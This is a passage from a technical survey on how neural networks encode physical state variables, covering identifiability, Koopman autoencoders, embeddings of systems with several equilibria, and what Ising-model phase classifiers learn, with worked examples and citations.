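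The result depends on T. The leaky spring still has 99% of its energy after 10 cycles but less than 0.01% after 10,000, so a claim that a network has approximately the right dynamics should include the length of time over which it holds.

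## How far data fix the state variables

A network that makes perfect predictions may use either of two encodings connected by a conjugacy. Identifiability is the extent to which data and assumptions determine hidden variables. Data and assumptions determine these variables only up to some class of transformations, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between two sets of variables related by a transformation in that class. The larger the class, the less reason there is to expect a trained network's variables to look familiar.

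### Grades of identifiability

If the data and assumptions determine a spring's state variables, position x and momentum p, only up to one of the classes below, a network could store other variables instead. The middle column gives an example for each class.

| Determined up to | The network may store | Linear probe for x |
|---|---|---|
| any smooth invertible change | x + p³ and p | can fail |
| order, and a separate invertible function of each variable | p and x + x³ | can fall short of R² = 1 |
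| an invertible linear map and a shift | x + p and x − 2p + 1 | R² = 1 |
| order and scale | 3p and −2x | R² = 1 |

The two middle grades overlap, but neither contains the other, because a separate function of each variable can be nonlinear and a linear map can combine variables.

The oldest results concern mixtures of sources, such as two people talking in a room with two microphones. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, the recordings are As, where s is the list of sources and A is a matrix of weights. Lyu and Fu (2022) point out in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that As = AQQ⁻¹s for any invertible matrix Q, so the sources Q⁻¹s with the weights AQ explain the recordings equally well. Assuming that the sources are statistically independent leaves only their order and scale undetermined.

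To see why independence helps, suppose the two sources are equally likely to be anywhere in a square. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, it stands on a corner, and when one new coordinate is at its extreme, the other must be at its midpoint. The new coordinates are therefore not independent, which makes the rotation detectable. This fails for two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) sources, because after scaling to equal variance they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The position and momentum of a spring jostled by heat are independent Gaussians, so we can't use snapshots without time stamps to distinguish the scaled x and p from any rotation of them.

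### Why independence fails for curved mixtures

When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is far too weak an assumption. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999, and Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, review the argument. It begins with a recipe for making independent variables out of any two recordings, y₁ and y₂:

1. Replace each value of y₁ by its rank u₁, the share of samples with a smaller y₁. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
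2. Among the samples that have the same u₁, replace y₂ by its rank u₂ within that group.

u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of u₁, so the two are independent. But u₁ is only the first microphone's recording on a new scale, so it still contains both voices.

Many other solutions follow from this one. The pairs (u₁, u₂) fill the unit square evenly, and any area-preserving map of the square onto itself keeps them evenly spread and therefore independent. One such map takes a disc inside the square and rotates each circle around the disc's centre by an angle that depends on the circle's radius and falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. Each new coordinate is then a nonlinear function of both old ones. A network trained only to output independent variables could learn any of these solutions.

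### What time order adds

Gresele and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different views of related states, one exact and one noisy, determine the sources up to their order and a separate function of each. They show that two successive moments of a recording can serve as these views if each source evolves independently of the others. Most mechanical systems don't meet this condition. For example, a spring's next position depends on its momentum as well as its present position.

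Without noise, time order alone does not restrict the variables much. Let f be the true rule for one time step and h any smooth relabelling of states. A network can store h(x), advance it by the conjugate rule h∘f∘h⁻¹, and undo h when it makes its prediction. Its predictions are exactly right for every h. If the networks are flexible enough, noiseless data therefore determine the state only up to a smooth conjugacy. Narrowing the choice further requires assumptions about noise or limits on the dynamics the network can learn.

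González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, show how noise can help. They consider systems of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + ε(t), y(t) = g(x(t)),

where ε is noise and y is the recording. An encoder turns each recording into a few numbers, called latents, and a learned dynamics model f̂ advances them by one step. Training is contrastive, which means that the model has to pick the true next recording out of a set that also contains recordings from random times. It scores each candidate by the squared distance between the predicted latents and the candidate's own.

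Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- f is invertible, and g never gives the same recording for two different states.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same spread at every step and no dependence between steps.
- The model has the form just described, plus a correction for states that occur more often than others, and training reaches the best possible loss on unlimited data.

The latents then equal Lx + b, where L is an invertible matrix and b a shift. The learned dynamics are

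f̂(z) = L f(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b,

which is the true rule after the same relabelling. A smooth conjugacy could have been anything, but this one has to be linear apart from the shift.

The noise can reveal when a network has stored a nonlinear function of a state variable. Suppose a network stored x + x³ instead of x, and the noise in x had a typical size of 0.01. The slope of x + x³ is 1 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, so the noise in the stored variable would be 0.01 at x = 0 and 0.04 at x = 1. The squared-distance score implicitly assumes equal noise everywhere, so these latents would fit the data worse. The noise doesn't reveal a linear map, which stretches it by the same amount at every point.

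González Laiz and colleagues' result is slightly stronger than "up to a linear map". L has to rescale the variables until the noise is equally strong in all directions, which leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Two networks that met the assumptions on the same data would therefore differ by a shift and a rotation or reflection. The orthogonal alignment in Dynamical Similarity Analysis would be the right way to match them.

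These assumptions are hard to meet in physics. One video frame of a spring doesn't show its velocity, so g gives the same recording for different states, and the researcher has to combine several frames. Planets move with almost no noise, but González Laiz and colleagues say that one must either know the form of the noise or inject some.

### Leaving out the dynamics model

Many contrastive methods have no dynamics model and train the latents of successive recordings to be close, which amounts to setting f̂(z) = z. If the true system is linear, with f(x) = Ax, the theorem would require z = LAL⁻¹z plus a constant for every z, which is impossible unless A leaves every state unchanged. González Laiz and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning without a dynamics model can't identify the latent dynamics.

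They tested this on simulated systems with a million samples each, which they passed through a random nonlinear network to produce 50-dimensional recordings. The agreement between true and recovered variables was:

| True system | Model's dynamics | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in three dimensions | none | 74% |
| Rotation in three dimensions | linear | 99% |
| Switching between several rotations | none | 77% |
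| Switching between several rotations | switching linear | 99.5% |
| Lorenz system, small steps and large noise | none | 99.7% |

The 74% is an average over runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The theorem gives no guarantee for the last row. The model probably did well there because the system barely moved in one step compared with the noise, so "no change" was nearly the correct dynamics.

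Other kinds of noise leave different ambiguities in the state variables. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) allows the variables to influence one another but requires each to have its own source of noise. The noise must also change enough with circumstances, as the wind on a drone might change with the weather. Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine both the states and the rule for advancing them, up to reordering the variables and applying a separate function to each. The conditions exclude simple Gaussian noise that looks the same after rotation, which left a rotation undetermined in González Laiz and colleagues' theorem.

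Both theorems assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu studied a related contrastive method with limited data and imperfect networks, and proved that it separates the sources better as the sample grows.

### What survives a linear change

For a linear system with matrix A, the learned matrix is LAL⁻¹, where L is the linear change of coordinates. Its individual entries mean little because they depend on L, but it has the same eigenvalues as A, and therefore the same rates of oscillation, growth and decay. Any smooth conjugacy preserves these eigenvalues.

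Take the spring with snapshots every 0.5 time units, and suppose a network stores x + p and p. The true and learned matrices are

| | Entries, row by row | Sum of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| A, for (x, p) | 0.878, 0.479; −0.479, 0.878 | 1.755 |
| LAL⁻¹, for (x + p, p) | 0.398, 0.959; −0.479, 1.357 | 1.755 |

The learned matrix doesn't look like a rotation, but its diagonal entries sum to 2 cos 0.5. That is the multiplier in the rule that predicts a spring's position from two earlier snapshots, so we can recover the stiffness from it as before.

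The energy can also be recovered, up to scale. With u = x + p and w = p, it becomes ½(u − w)² + ½w². The only quadratic functions of u and w that stay constant under the learned matrix are multiples of this expression, so a researcher could find it without knowing L. But identifying which combination of the latents is the position also requires knowing how the latents relate to the recordings.

A linear change of variables also preserves the degree of a polynomial law. The Lorenz equations contain products of two variables, and they still have no terms of higher degree after a linear change and a shift. A general smooth change can raise the degree. The spring's linear law, for example, gained a fifth-power term when written in the sheared variables x + v³ and v.

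### Counting variables in video

The number of state variables stays the same even under a general smooth change of variables. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this number in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. They trained networks on videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each network compressed two successive frames into a list of latents and predicted the next two frames from it. The lists were much longer than necessary, but the latent values that occurred in practice lay near a surface of lower dimension.

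Chen and colleagues estimated that dimension by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. They then trained another network to compress the latents into that many numbers, which they called neural state variables.

A rigid double pendulum has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. According to a press release by Columbia Engineering (2022), the program estimated 4.7, which is impressive for a method that starts from pixels. Chen and colleagues reported 4 because they rounded their estimates to the nearest even integer, using the fact from mechanics that positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given 5.

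The variables themselves were harder to understand. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

Identifiability theory leads us to expect this. If the squeezing network applies any smooth relabelling and the next network undoes it, the training loss stays the same, so the loss does not favour angles and velocities over other variables. The press release says in its headline that the roboticists discovered "alternative physics" and concludes that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. The experiment supports only a more modest version of that claim, because different variables can describe the same physics.

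Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from the neural state variables. For the rigid double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. Using the same number of principal components of the longest latent lists instead gave angle errors of 29 and 46 degrees. The neural state variables therefore encode much of the ordinary state in an unfamiliar form, but the errors are too large to show how complete the encoding is.

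Two quantities can be informative about a system without being a set of state variables. Chen and colleagues suggest that the kinetic and potential energies of a single pendulum could replace its angle and angular velocity. However, the energies don't depend on which side the pendulum is on or which way it is swinging. Four states generally share one pair of energies, so the change of variables isn't invertible.

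Counting state variables by counting latents also requires a smoothness assumption. Two decimals such as 0.123 and 0.987 can be interleaved digit by digit into the single number 0.192837 and separated again. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, note that a single latent could therefore hold everything in principle. They prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latents as there are independent quantities the answers depend on.

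### SciNet and the planets

Iten and colleagues' network, SciNet, compresses observations into a few latent variables and makes predictions about the system from them. In the best-known test, it was trained to predict the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth in later weeks from their initial directions. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with both planets on circular orbits. After training, SciNet's two latent variables were linear combinations of the heliocentric angles, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

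The design strongly favoured this result. SciNet had exactly two latents, and its time step could only add a learned constant to each. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down and moves backwards, so its direction can't grow by a fixed amount every week. On circular orbits, the heliocentric angles grow steadily, by about 6.9 degrees a week for Earth and 3.7 for Mars. Any linear combination of them also changes at a constant rate, so the network could mix the two angles and still satisfy the constraint. Earth's angle was practically in the input already, because the direction from Earth to the Sun is always opposite to the direction from the Sun to Earth.

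A fixed step doesn't select heliocentric angles in general, because real orbits are ellipses. Mars's heliocentric angle runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind uniform motion. SciNet's time step would instead suit the mean anomaly, an angle that grows uniformly by definition. For a spring, it would suit the phase θ rather than the position.

The two angles also do not determine whether the Sun is at the centre. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the arrow from the Sun to Mars minus the arrow from the Sun to Earth. An astronomer who puts Earth at the centre can use these two arrows to trace a large circle around Earth and a smaller circle whose centre moves along the large one. That model has the same two steadily growing angles and predicts the same directions in the sky. SciNet found variables that are convenient for both descriptions, and Iten and colleagues interpreted them as heliocentric.

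In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) removed the fixed step and let the network learn a differential equation for its latents. The latents were again linear combinations of the heliocentric angles and changed at constant rates. For a body moving under gravity, the network stored combinations of the distance r and its rate of change dr/dt. For a quantum particle, it stored combinations of the wave function and its slope, although the data contained only the particle's probability density.

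Theory doesn't guarantee results this tidy, because a flexible differential equation can accommodate any smooth relabelling of the state variables. The small networks and the penalty on dependent latents may have favoured simple variables. The gravity test was also fairly easy to pass. Li and colleagues checked for linear combinations at individual moments, and at any one moment all the states lay along a single curve, because every simulated body started with the same speed at right angles to the line joining it to the centre.

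To separate the mixed variables, they then assumed that the equations were second-order, as most equations of motion are. This separated the variables for gravity and for the quantum particle, but not for a particle with spin, which needs four variables.

### Forces inside a graph network

When the network's structure reflects how forces combine, it can narrow the class of changes further. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks, which have such a structure, on simulated particles that push and pull one another. One part of a graph network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and another part calculates the particle's acceleration from the total.

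Newton's theory has the same structure, with forces as the messages. Cranmer and colleagues found that the messages in suitably constrained networks were linear combinations of the true force components. A short calculation shows why they need not be the components themselves. Let Fⱼ be the force that particle j exerts on a given particle, and suppose the message is MFⱼ for some invertible matrix M. The total is then

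MF₁ + MF₂ + … = M(F₁ + F₂ + …).

The next layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If training replaces W with WM⁻¹, the layer computes W(F₁ + F₂ + …), as it would if the messages were forces. The predictions and their errors are the same for every invertible M.

Adding the messages rules out nonlinear changes, though. Suppose particles on a line send the cubes of the forces as messages. Forces of 1 and 3 give a total message of 28 and a net force of 4. Forces of 0 and about 3.04 also give a total message of 28, but their net force is about 3.04. The next layer receives the same input in both cases, so its output must be wrong for at least one of them. So if a message has only as many numbers as the force has components, and the network must handle every combination of forces, the messages must be a linear function of the force, plus possibly a constant.

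Longer messages restore much of the network's freedom in how it encodes the force. Some components may encode the force while others hold quantities that the next layer discards or cancels. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried a sparsity penalty, which adds the absolute values of the message components to the loss. Components that don't improve the predictions shrink toward zero, and the few that still vary can be compared with the force.

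The penalty restricts the number of active components more than the choice of axes. If forces are equally common in all directions, rotating the axes leaves the average absolute value of each component unchanged, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. A researcher should then expect rotated forces, and a linear fit is the right way to look for them.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the approach to the solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). Their network had to learn both the force and the masses from 30 years of trajectories for the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws and required the learned force to rotate with the system. A search for formulas that fitted this force then recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

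These assumptions leave almost no choice of variables. In three dimensions, the only matrices M compatible with every rotation are multiples of the identity. Multiplying all forces and masses by the same number leaves every acceleration unchanged, so the data fix only the ratios of the masses. Lemos and colleagues obtained familiar variables by supplying most of mechanics in advance, so the network had to learn only the force law and the masses.

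## Linear encodings of nonlinear physics

SciNet's time step could only add a constant to each latent, so training had to find variables that change at a constant rate. A Koopman autoencoder uses a less restrictive rule and multiplies the vector of latents by a fixed matrix at each step. Even if the physics is nonlinear, the network has to find variables in which it becomes linear. A short list of such variables can express the law exactly for some systems, but no finite list can for others, including the frictionless pendulum.

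### The Koopman operator

Let f be the rule that carries a state x to the next state, and let g be any function of the state, such as a position or an energy. The Koopman operator K, which Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931, turns g into the function

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x)),

which gives the value that g will have one step later. For any functions g and h and any numbers a and b,

K(ag + bh)(x) = a g(f(x)) + b h(f(x)) = a (Kg)(x) + b (Kh)(x).

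K is therefore linear whether or not f is. However, K acts on all functions of the state, and these cannot all be written as weighted sums of a single finite set of functions.

A finite matrix is enough if we can find a finite list of functions that K turns into weighted sums of one another. The functions we can build from such a list form an invariant subspace. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, discuss what has become the standard example:

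dx₁/dt = μx₁ and dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − x₁²).

The square makes this nonlinear. Now let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁². By the chain rule, dy₃/dt = 2x₁ · μx₁ = 2μy₃, so all three rates of change are weighted sums of y₁, y₂ and y₃. The weights form this matrix:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dy₁/dt | μ | 0 | 0 |
| dy₂/dt | 0 | λ | −λ |
| dy₃/dt | 0 | 0 | 2μ |

The linear form is exact, but its matrix also governs lists such as (1, 0, 5), which match no state of the original system. The states of the original system lie on the curved surface y₃ = y₁² and stay on it as they evolve. The original law therefore corresponds to the matrix and the surface together.

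Adding functions doesn't always work. A frictionless pendulum obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −sin x, so we might add sin x to the list. Its rate of change is v cos x, whose own rate of change is −sin x cos x − v² sin x, and each function we add requires us to add more functions.

### Where energy and frequency reappear

An eigenfunction of the Koopman operator is a function φ that the dynamics only multiply by a number. In continuous time this means dφ/dt = sφ, where s is the eigenvalue, so φ changes by a factor of e^(st) over a time t. A conserved quantity has dφ/dt = 0, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.

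Frequencies appear as imaginary eigenvalues. For the spring, take φ = x + ip. Then

dφ/dt = p − ix = −iφ,

so the eigenvalue is −i and the angular frequency is 1. The complex conjugate x − ip has eigenvalue +i. When we multiply two eigenfunctions, their eigenvalues add, so (x + ip)(x − ip) = x² + p² has eigenvalue 0. This is twice the energy. In general, the real part of an eigenvalue is a rate of growth or decay. Hamiltonian flows preserve volume in phase space, which leaves the average square of any function unchanged and so forces the eigenvalues to be purely imaginary. (Brunton and colleagues call the continuous-time operator self-adjoint for these systems, but that would make the eigenvalues real. It is skew-adjoint.)

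In the standard example, x₁ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ, and

x₂ − bx₁², with b = λ/(λ − 2μ),

is one with eigenvalue λ. These two functions determine the state, so a network could store them alone and advance each by multiplication. This is a smooth conjugacy to a linear system with two variables. If λ = 2μ, the formula for b divides by zero, but the three-variable version still works.

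As with the sheared spring, a linear probe for x₂ would score worse on such a network over a wider range of states, even though the encoding is exact.

Requiring linear dynamics does not determine the variables either. For the spring, (1 + E)(x + ip) is also an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −i because the energy E is conserved. A network could therefore store (1 + E)x and (1 + E)p, which rotate exactly as x and p do.

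### Koopman autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns the state into latents and a decoder that turns them back. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, put a matrix K between the two. With h for the encoder and d for the decoder, they trained all three parts to reduce these errors:

- reconstruction, ‖x − d(h(x))‖
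- linearity, ‖h(f(x)) − K h(x)‖
- prediction, ‖f(x) − d(K h(x))‖.

They also applied the last two over several steps, using powers of K. The linearity error measures how far the network is from satisfying the conjugacy equation h∘f = g∘h, where g must be a matrix. The reconstruction error rules out the trivial solution, an encoder that always outputs zeros. On the standard example, the network found the correct eigenvalues.

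Researchers in 2026 still use this design. *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) takes it as the baseline and adds a penalty that pushes K toward a unitary matrix, so that repeated multiplication by K doesn't make values grow without bound or shrink to zero. The penalty suits a frictionless system, but with friction it works against the true decay rates. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) uses an invertible encoder, which makes reconstruction exact. Such an encoder alone has only as many latents as inputs, and a closed list often needs more, so the method adds some. *Koopman-Operator Spectral Decomposition for Nonlinear Motion Suppression in Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI* (2026) applies Koopman methods to motion in head and neck scans.

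For many physical systems, a finite set of latents can only approximate an invariant subspace. *Learning Time-Varying Graph Signals via Koopman* (2025) presents this limit as general, but the standard example is an exception, because three functions span an exactly invariant subspace.

### The pendulum

Lusch and colleagues trained their network on 15,000 simulated trajectories of a frictionless pendulum, with swings of up to about 172 degrees. Each trajectory lasted one time unit, while the pendulum's period is about 6.3 time units for small swings and about 16 for the largest in the data.

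No finite matrix can reproduce this range exactly. A matrix has finitely many eigenvalues, so the closed orbits of a linear system can have only finitely many different periods. A one-to-one encoding has to preserve every period, and the pendulum has a continuous range of them.

Lusch and colleagues therefore let the matrix vary. A second network takes the squared radius r² = y₁² + y₂² of the two latents and outputs a frequency ω, and each time step rotates the latents through the angle ωΔt. Rotation leaves r unchanged, so each motion keeps its own frequency. After training, the latents traced nearly concentric circles. Predictions reached 10% relative error sooner for swings with more energy.

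They describe the latent dynamics as "truly linear", which holds only on each circle separately. In a linear system the sum of two solutions is another solution, but adding a slow, wide swing to a fast, narrow one doesn't give a third swing here. What the design can express exactly is

dE/dt = 0 and dθ/dt = ω(E),

with r as a stand-in for the energy E. This is the pendulum's law in energy and phase, a form that physicists have long used. If the network learned it accurately, it learned the correct law, but in a nonlinear form.

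### The continuous spectrum

The pendulum's Koopman operator has a continuous spectrum because the pendulum's possible frequencies fill an interval. Any single swing has only one basic frequency and its multiples, but in a chaotic system, a single trajectory can contain a continuous range of frequencies.

For the logistic map at its most chaotic setting, f(x) = 4x(1 − x), the Koopman operator turns the function x into 4x − 4x², then into a polynomial of degree 4, then degree 8, and so on. Weighted sums of a finite list of functions cannot produce all of these polynomials. Over a long run from a typical start, x is uncorrelated with all its later values, as white noise is, so its power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency, is flat.

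Each step multiplies an eigenfunction by a number, so it stays perfectly correlated with its own future. In this map all such correlations decay to zero, so the only eigenfunctions with a finite average square are constants. A finite matrix fitted to the data still has eigenvalues, but they describe a small set of oscillations and decays that approximate the map for a few steps. *Bilevel optimization for data-driven learning of Koopman embeddings using kernel-based autoencoders* (2026) still lists the continuous spectrum among the challenges for these methods.

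### Systems with several places to settle

A ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys has several equilibria, since it can come to rest in either valley or, in rare cases, on the ridge between them. A linear system can also have several equilibria. If its matrix has eigenvalue 0, they fill at least a whole line. Brunton and colleagues, however, argued that a linear system has only one equilibrium, and therefore that no system with several has a finite-dimensional invariant subspace containing the state variables. Others repeated this claim widely, often in the stronger form that no one-to-one linear encoding of such a system exists at all.

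Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, worked out which extra conditions make a claim of this kind true. A limit set is the set of points that a trajectory keeps coming back to, or settles on, as time goes on, such as an equilibrium or a closed orbit. Their theorem assumes that:

- the encoder is continuous, and its outputs follow a finite linear system
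- the states form a connected region, and each trajectory stays within some closed and bounded part of it
- the region has at most countably many limit sets.

The encoder must then send all the limit sets to the same place. If there is more than one, the encoder isn't one-to-one, so no decoder can recover the state.

Two starting points for the ball can be very close together but on opposite sides of the boundary between the valleys. A continuous encoder gives these points nearly equal codes. The difference between two trajectories of a linear system is itself a trajectory of that system, and if the motions are bounded, it can grow by at most some fixed factor. The codes of the two final resting places therefore differ by at most that factor times the initial difference. Since we can make the initial difference as small as we like, the codes of the resting places must be equal, and exactly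 linear latents can't encode which valley the ball ends up in.

Each condition is needed, because examples that break one of them can have a one-to-one linear encoding despite several equilibria. Liu and colleagues drop continuity. Their system on a line,

dx/dt = x(1 − x²)/(1 + x²),

has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, which cut the line into four pieces. They map each piece onto its own horizontal line in a plane, where points move at a constant speed, and map the equilibria to three points on another line, where nothing moves. The result is linear and one-to-one, but it jumps at every equilibrium.

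*Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) gives a smooth example, a sphere spinning about its axis. The motion has two isolated equilibria, at the poles, and is linear in three-dimensional space because it is a rotation. The theorem does not apply because every circle of latitude is a limit set, so there are uncountably many limit sets.

*Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) gives a counterexample with a flat state space. It starts with the linear system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, dz/dt = 0, cuts the same quarter out of the planes z = 0 and z = 1, and joins the two planes with a smooth band of trajectories. The resulting surface is a bent plane with two isolated equilibria, and some of its trajectories run off to infinity both forward and backward in time. A version in 20 dimensions also has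 the state variables among its linear coordinates, so even the original, narrower claim is false.

Liu and colleagues also apply their theorem to the chaotic Lorenz system. Their conclusion follows from the argument about the ball, since nearby chaotic trajectories separate, which nearby bounded trajectories of a linear system can't do. Their use of the theorem looks incomplete, though, because a chaotic attractor generally contains uncountably many limit sets.

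A second theorem covers encoders learned from data. If a continuous encoder gives two limit sets different codes, then no linear system will exactly fit its codes for enough samples taken at short enough intervals. The losses of a Koopman autoencoder trained on the ball therefore conflict, because reconstruction requires different codes for the two valleys and exact linearity requires the same code for both. Training can only reach a compromise between the two losses.

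### Exact in one region, or approximate

A linear encoding that works in only one region can still be exact there. Take dx/dt = x² − 1, which has equilibria at −1 and 1. Everything that starts below 1 settles at −1. Liu and colleagues point out that in this region

z = (x + 1)/(x − 1) obeys dz/dt = −2z.

The inverse is x = (z + 1)/(z − 1), so z contains the complete law for x below 1. But z is −19 at x = 0.9 and −199 at x = 0.99, and it is undefined at x = 1. Kvalheim and Arathoon prove that one-to-one continuous linear encodings of a basin of attraction always diverge at the basin's boundary. Latents that grow without limit near a boundary may therefore be a sign of an exact law rather than of failed training.

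Friction can make an exact encoding possible. Their results imply that a damped pendulum has a continuous, one-to-one linear encoding on the states from which it settles to hanging at rest. If the pendulum oscillates as it settles, a classical theorem lets us choose a smooth encoding. The linear encoding has a single frequency, that of tiny swings, even though wide swings are slower. The encoder compensates by shifting the phase by an amount that depends on the size of the swing. With a drag of 0.001 times the velocity, this shift changes by about ten full turns between rest and a swing of one radian. A network would struggle to learn such a function, so the existence of an exact encoding doesn't mean that training will find it.

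When the chosen functions don't form an invariant subspace, the fitted matrix is only a projection. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) draws this distinction. The small-angle formula for the frictionless pendulum, which replaces sin x with x, is a simple approximation of this kind. Its prediction takes more than 260 cycles to drift half a cycle out of step for a swing of 10 degrees, but fewer than three for a swing of 90 degrees.

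It seems right to call a finite linear encoding the same law in other variables if the decoder recovers every state in a stated region and one fixed matrix advances the latents correctly from all of them. The encoding is then a smooth conjugacy onto a surface inside the linear system, provided the encoder and decoder are smooth. If the matrix leaves an error that more data and training can't remove, the encoding is an approximation, and any claim about it needs a range of states as well as a length of time. (Fitting a separate matrix to each region would reduce the error, but it could also turn one law into a patchwork.)

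A researcher can test this by starting the network from states outside the training range or by adding latents. With an exact encoding, extra latents don't change the existing eigenvalues. For the pendulum, they add new frequencies, because the matrix can only approximate a continuous range of frequencies with a finite set. Correct eigenvalues alone are weaker evidence, because two systems can have equivalent Koopman operators without being conjugate, as Godara and colleagues showed.

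## What phase classifiers learn

Predicting trajectories requires a network to get many numbers right, but even this leaves its internal variables largely undetermined. A phase classifier has a much easier task. It receives a snapshot of a material and outputs only which of two phases the material is in, so it could use many different quantities to reach a correct answer.

### Magnets and order parameters

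Phases are distinct forms of matter, such as liquid and gas. An order parameter is a quantity whose value distinguishes two phases, and typically it is zero in one and nonzero in the other. The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It consists of a grid of spins, each either +1 or −1, with energy

E = −Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. At temperature T, a configuration S of the whole grid occurs with probability

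P(S) = e^(−E(S)/T) / Z(T),

where Z(T) makes the probabilities add up to 1. On a large square grid, most spins point the same way below T = 2/ln(1 + √2), about 2.27. Above that temperature, the two directions balance. The order parameter is the size |m| of the magnetisation m, which is the average spin.

*Machine learning phases of matter* (Carrasquilla and Melko, 2016) trained a network with 100 hidden units to label simulated configurations as low- or high-temperature. The network correctly labeled 94% of test configurations on a 10 × 10 grid and up to 99% on a 40 × 40 grid. A network trained on square grids also located the transition on a triangular grid, estimating its temperature as 3.636, close to the exact value of 3.641.

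To find out what such a network computes, they trained a smaller one with three hidden units. Before training, the input to each unit had no particular relation to the magnetisation m, but afterwards it was approximately a linear function of m. They also built a three-unit network by hand that compares m with a threshold, and it classified the configurations very accurately. This is good evidence that the small network learned the magnetisation, but it doesn't prove that the larger one did.

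### A topological phase without topology

Carrasquilla and Melko's final example has no such order parameter. In the Ising gauge theory, the spins are on the edges of a square grid, and the energy is minus the sum of the products of the four spins around each square. At zero temperature, every product is +1. Flipping the four spins that meet at a grid point changes none of the products, because each adjacent square contains two of those spins. These flips are the theory's gauge transformations.

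*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes this zero-temperature state as a topological phase, which has a global order parameter but no local one. The order involves closed loops of spins that can extend across the whole grid.

An ordinary fully connected network did no better than guessing when Carrasquilla and Melko asked it to separate zero-temperature configurations from infinitely hot ones. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly. They then altered the zero-temperature configurations in two ways:

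- They flipped spins at regular intervals, which broke many of the local constraints but left the topological order intact. The network now classified most of these configurations as hot, and its overall accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%.
- They cut configurations into four pieces and stitched together pieces from different ones. This disrupted the extended loops but left the constraints satisfied everywhere except along the seams. The network still classified the results as zero-temperature, with high confidence.

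The network had therefore learned to check the local constraints and ignored the topological order that makes the phase interesting to physicists. A hand-built network that checks each square also scored 100%. Checking the constraints is a correct solution to this task because a randomly chosen configuration almost certainly violates at least one of them.

### Shrinking the field of view

Altered test sets work when the researcher already has two candidate explanations. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, wanted to extract a formula without knowing the order parameter beforehand. Their network first applies the same function f to every small patch of the grid, then averages the results, and finally turns the average into a probability. The method has three steps:

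1. Train the network with a large patch, then retrain it with smaller and smaller patches until accuracy drops.
2. Take the smallest patch that still works and write down the most general function that a network with this patch can compute.
3. Fit the network's output, before its conversion to a probability, with a simple formula of that form.

On a 28 × 28 Ising grid, the losses on held-out data were:

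| Patch | Loss |
|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.023 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.19 |
| no patch (guessing) | 0.69 |

With a 1 × 1 patch, f sees a single spin s. Since s² = 1, any power series in s reduces to a constant plus a multiple of s, so the average can only contain m. A plot of the network's output against |m| then gave a straight line, and the decision function was

probability = sigmoid(w|m| + b),

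where w and b are numbers and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a 1 × 2 patch, f can also contain the product of two neighbouring spins. The output followed the average of that product, which is the energy per spin up to sign and scale. One architecture thus yielded the magnetisation at one patch size and the energy at the next.

Each patch size requires a newly trained network, so the results for small patches show which quantities are sufficient for the task, but not whether the 28 × 28 network used the energy, the magnetisation or something else.

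### Why the energy is enough

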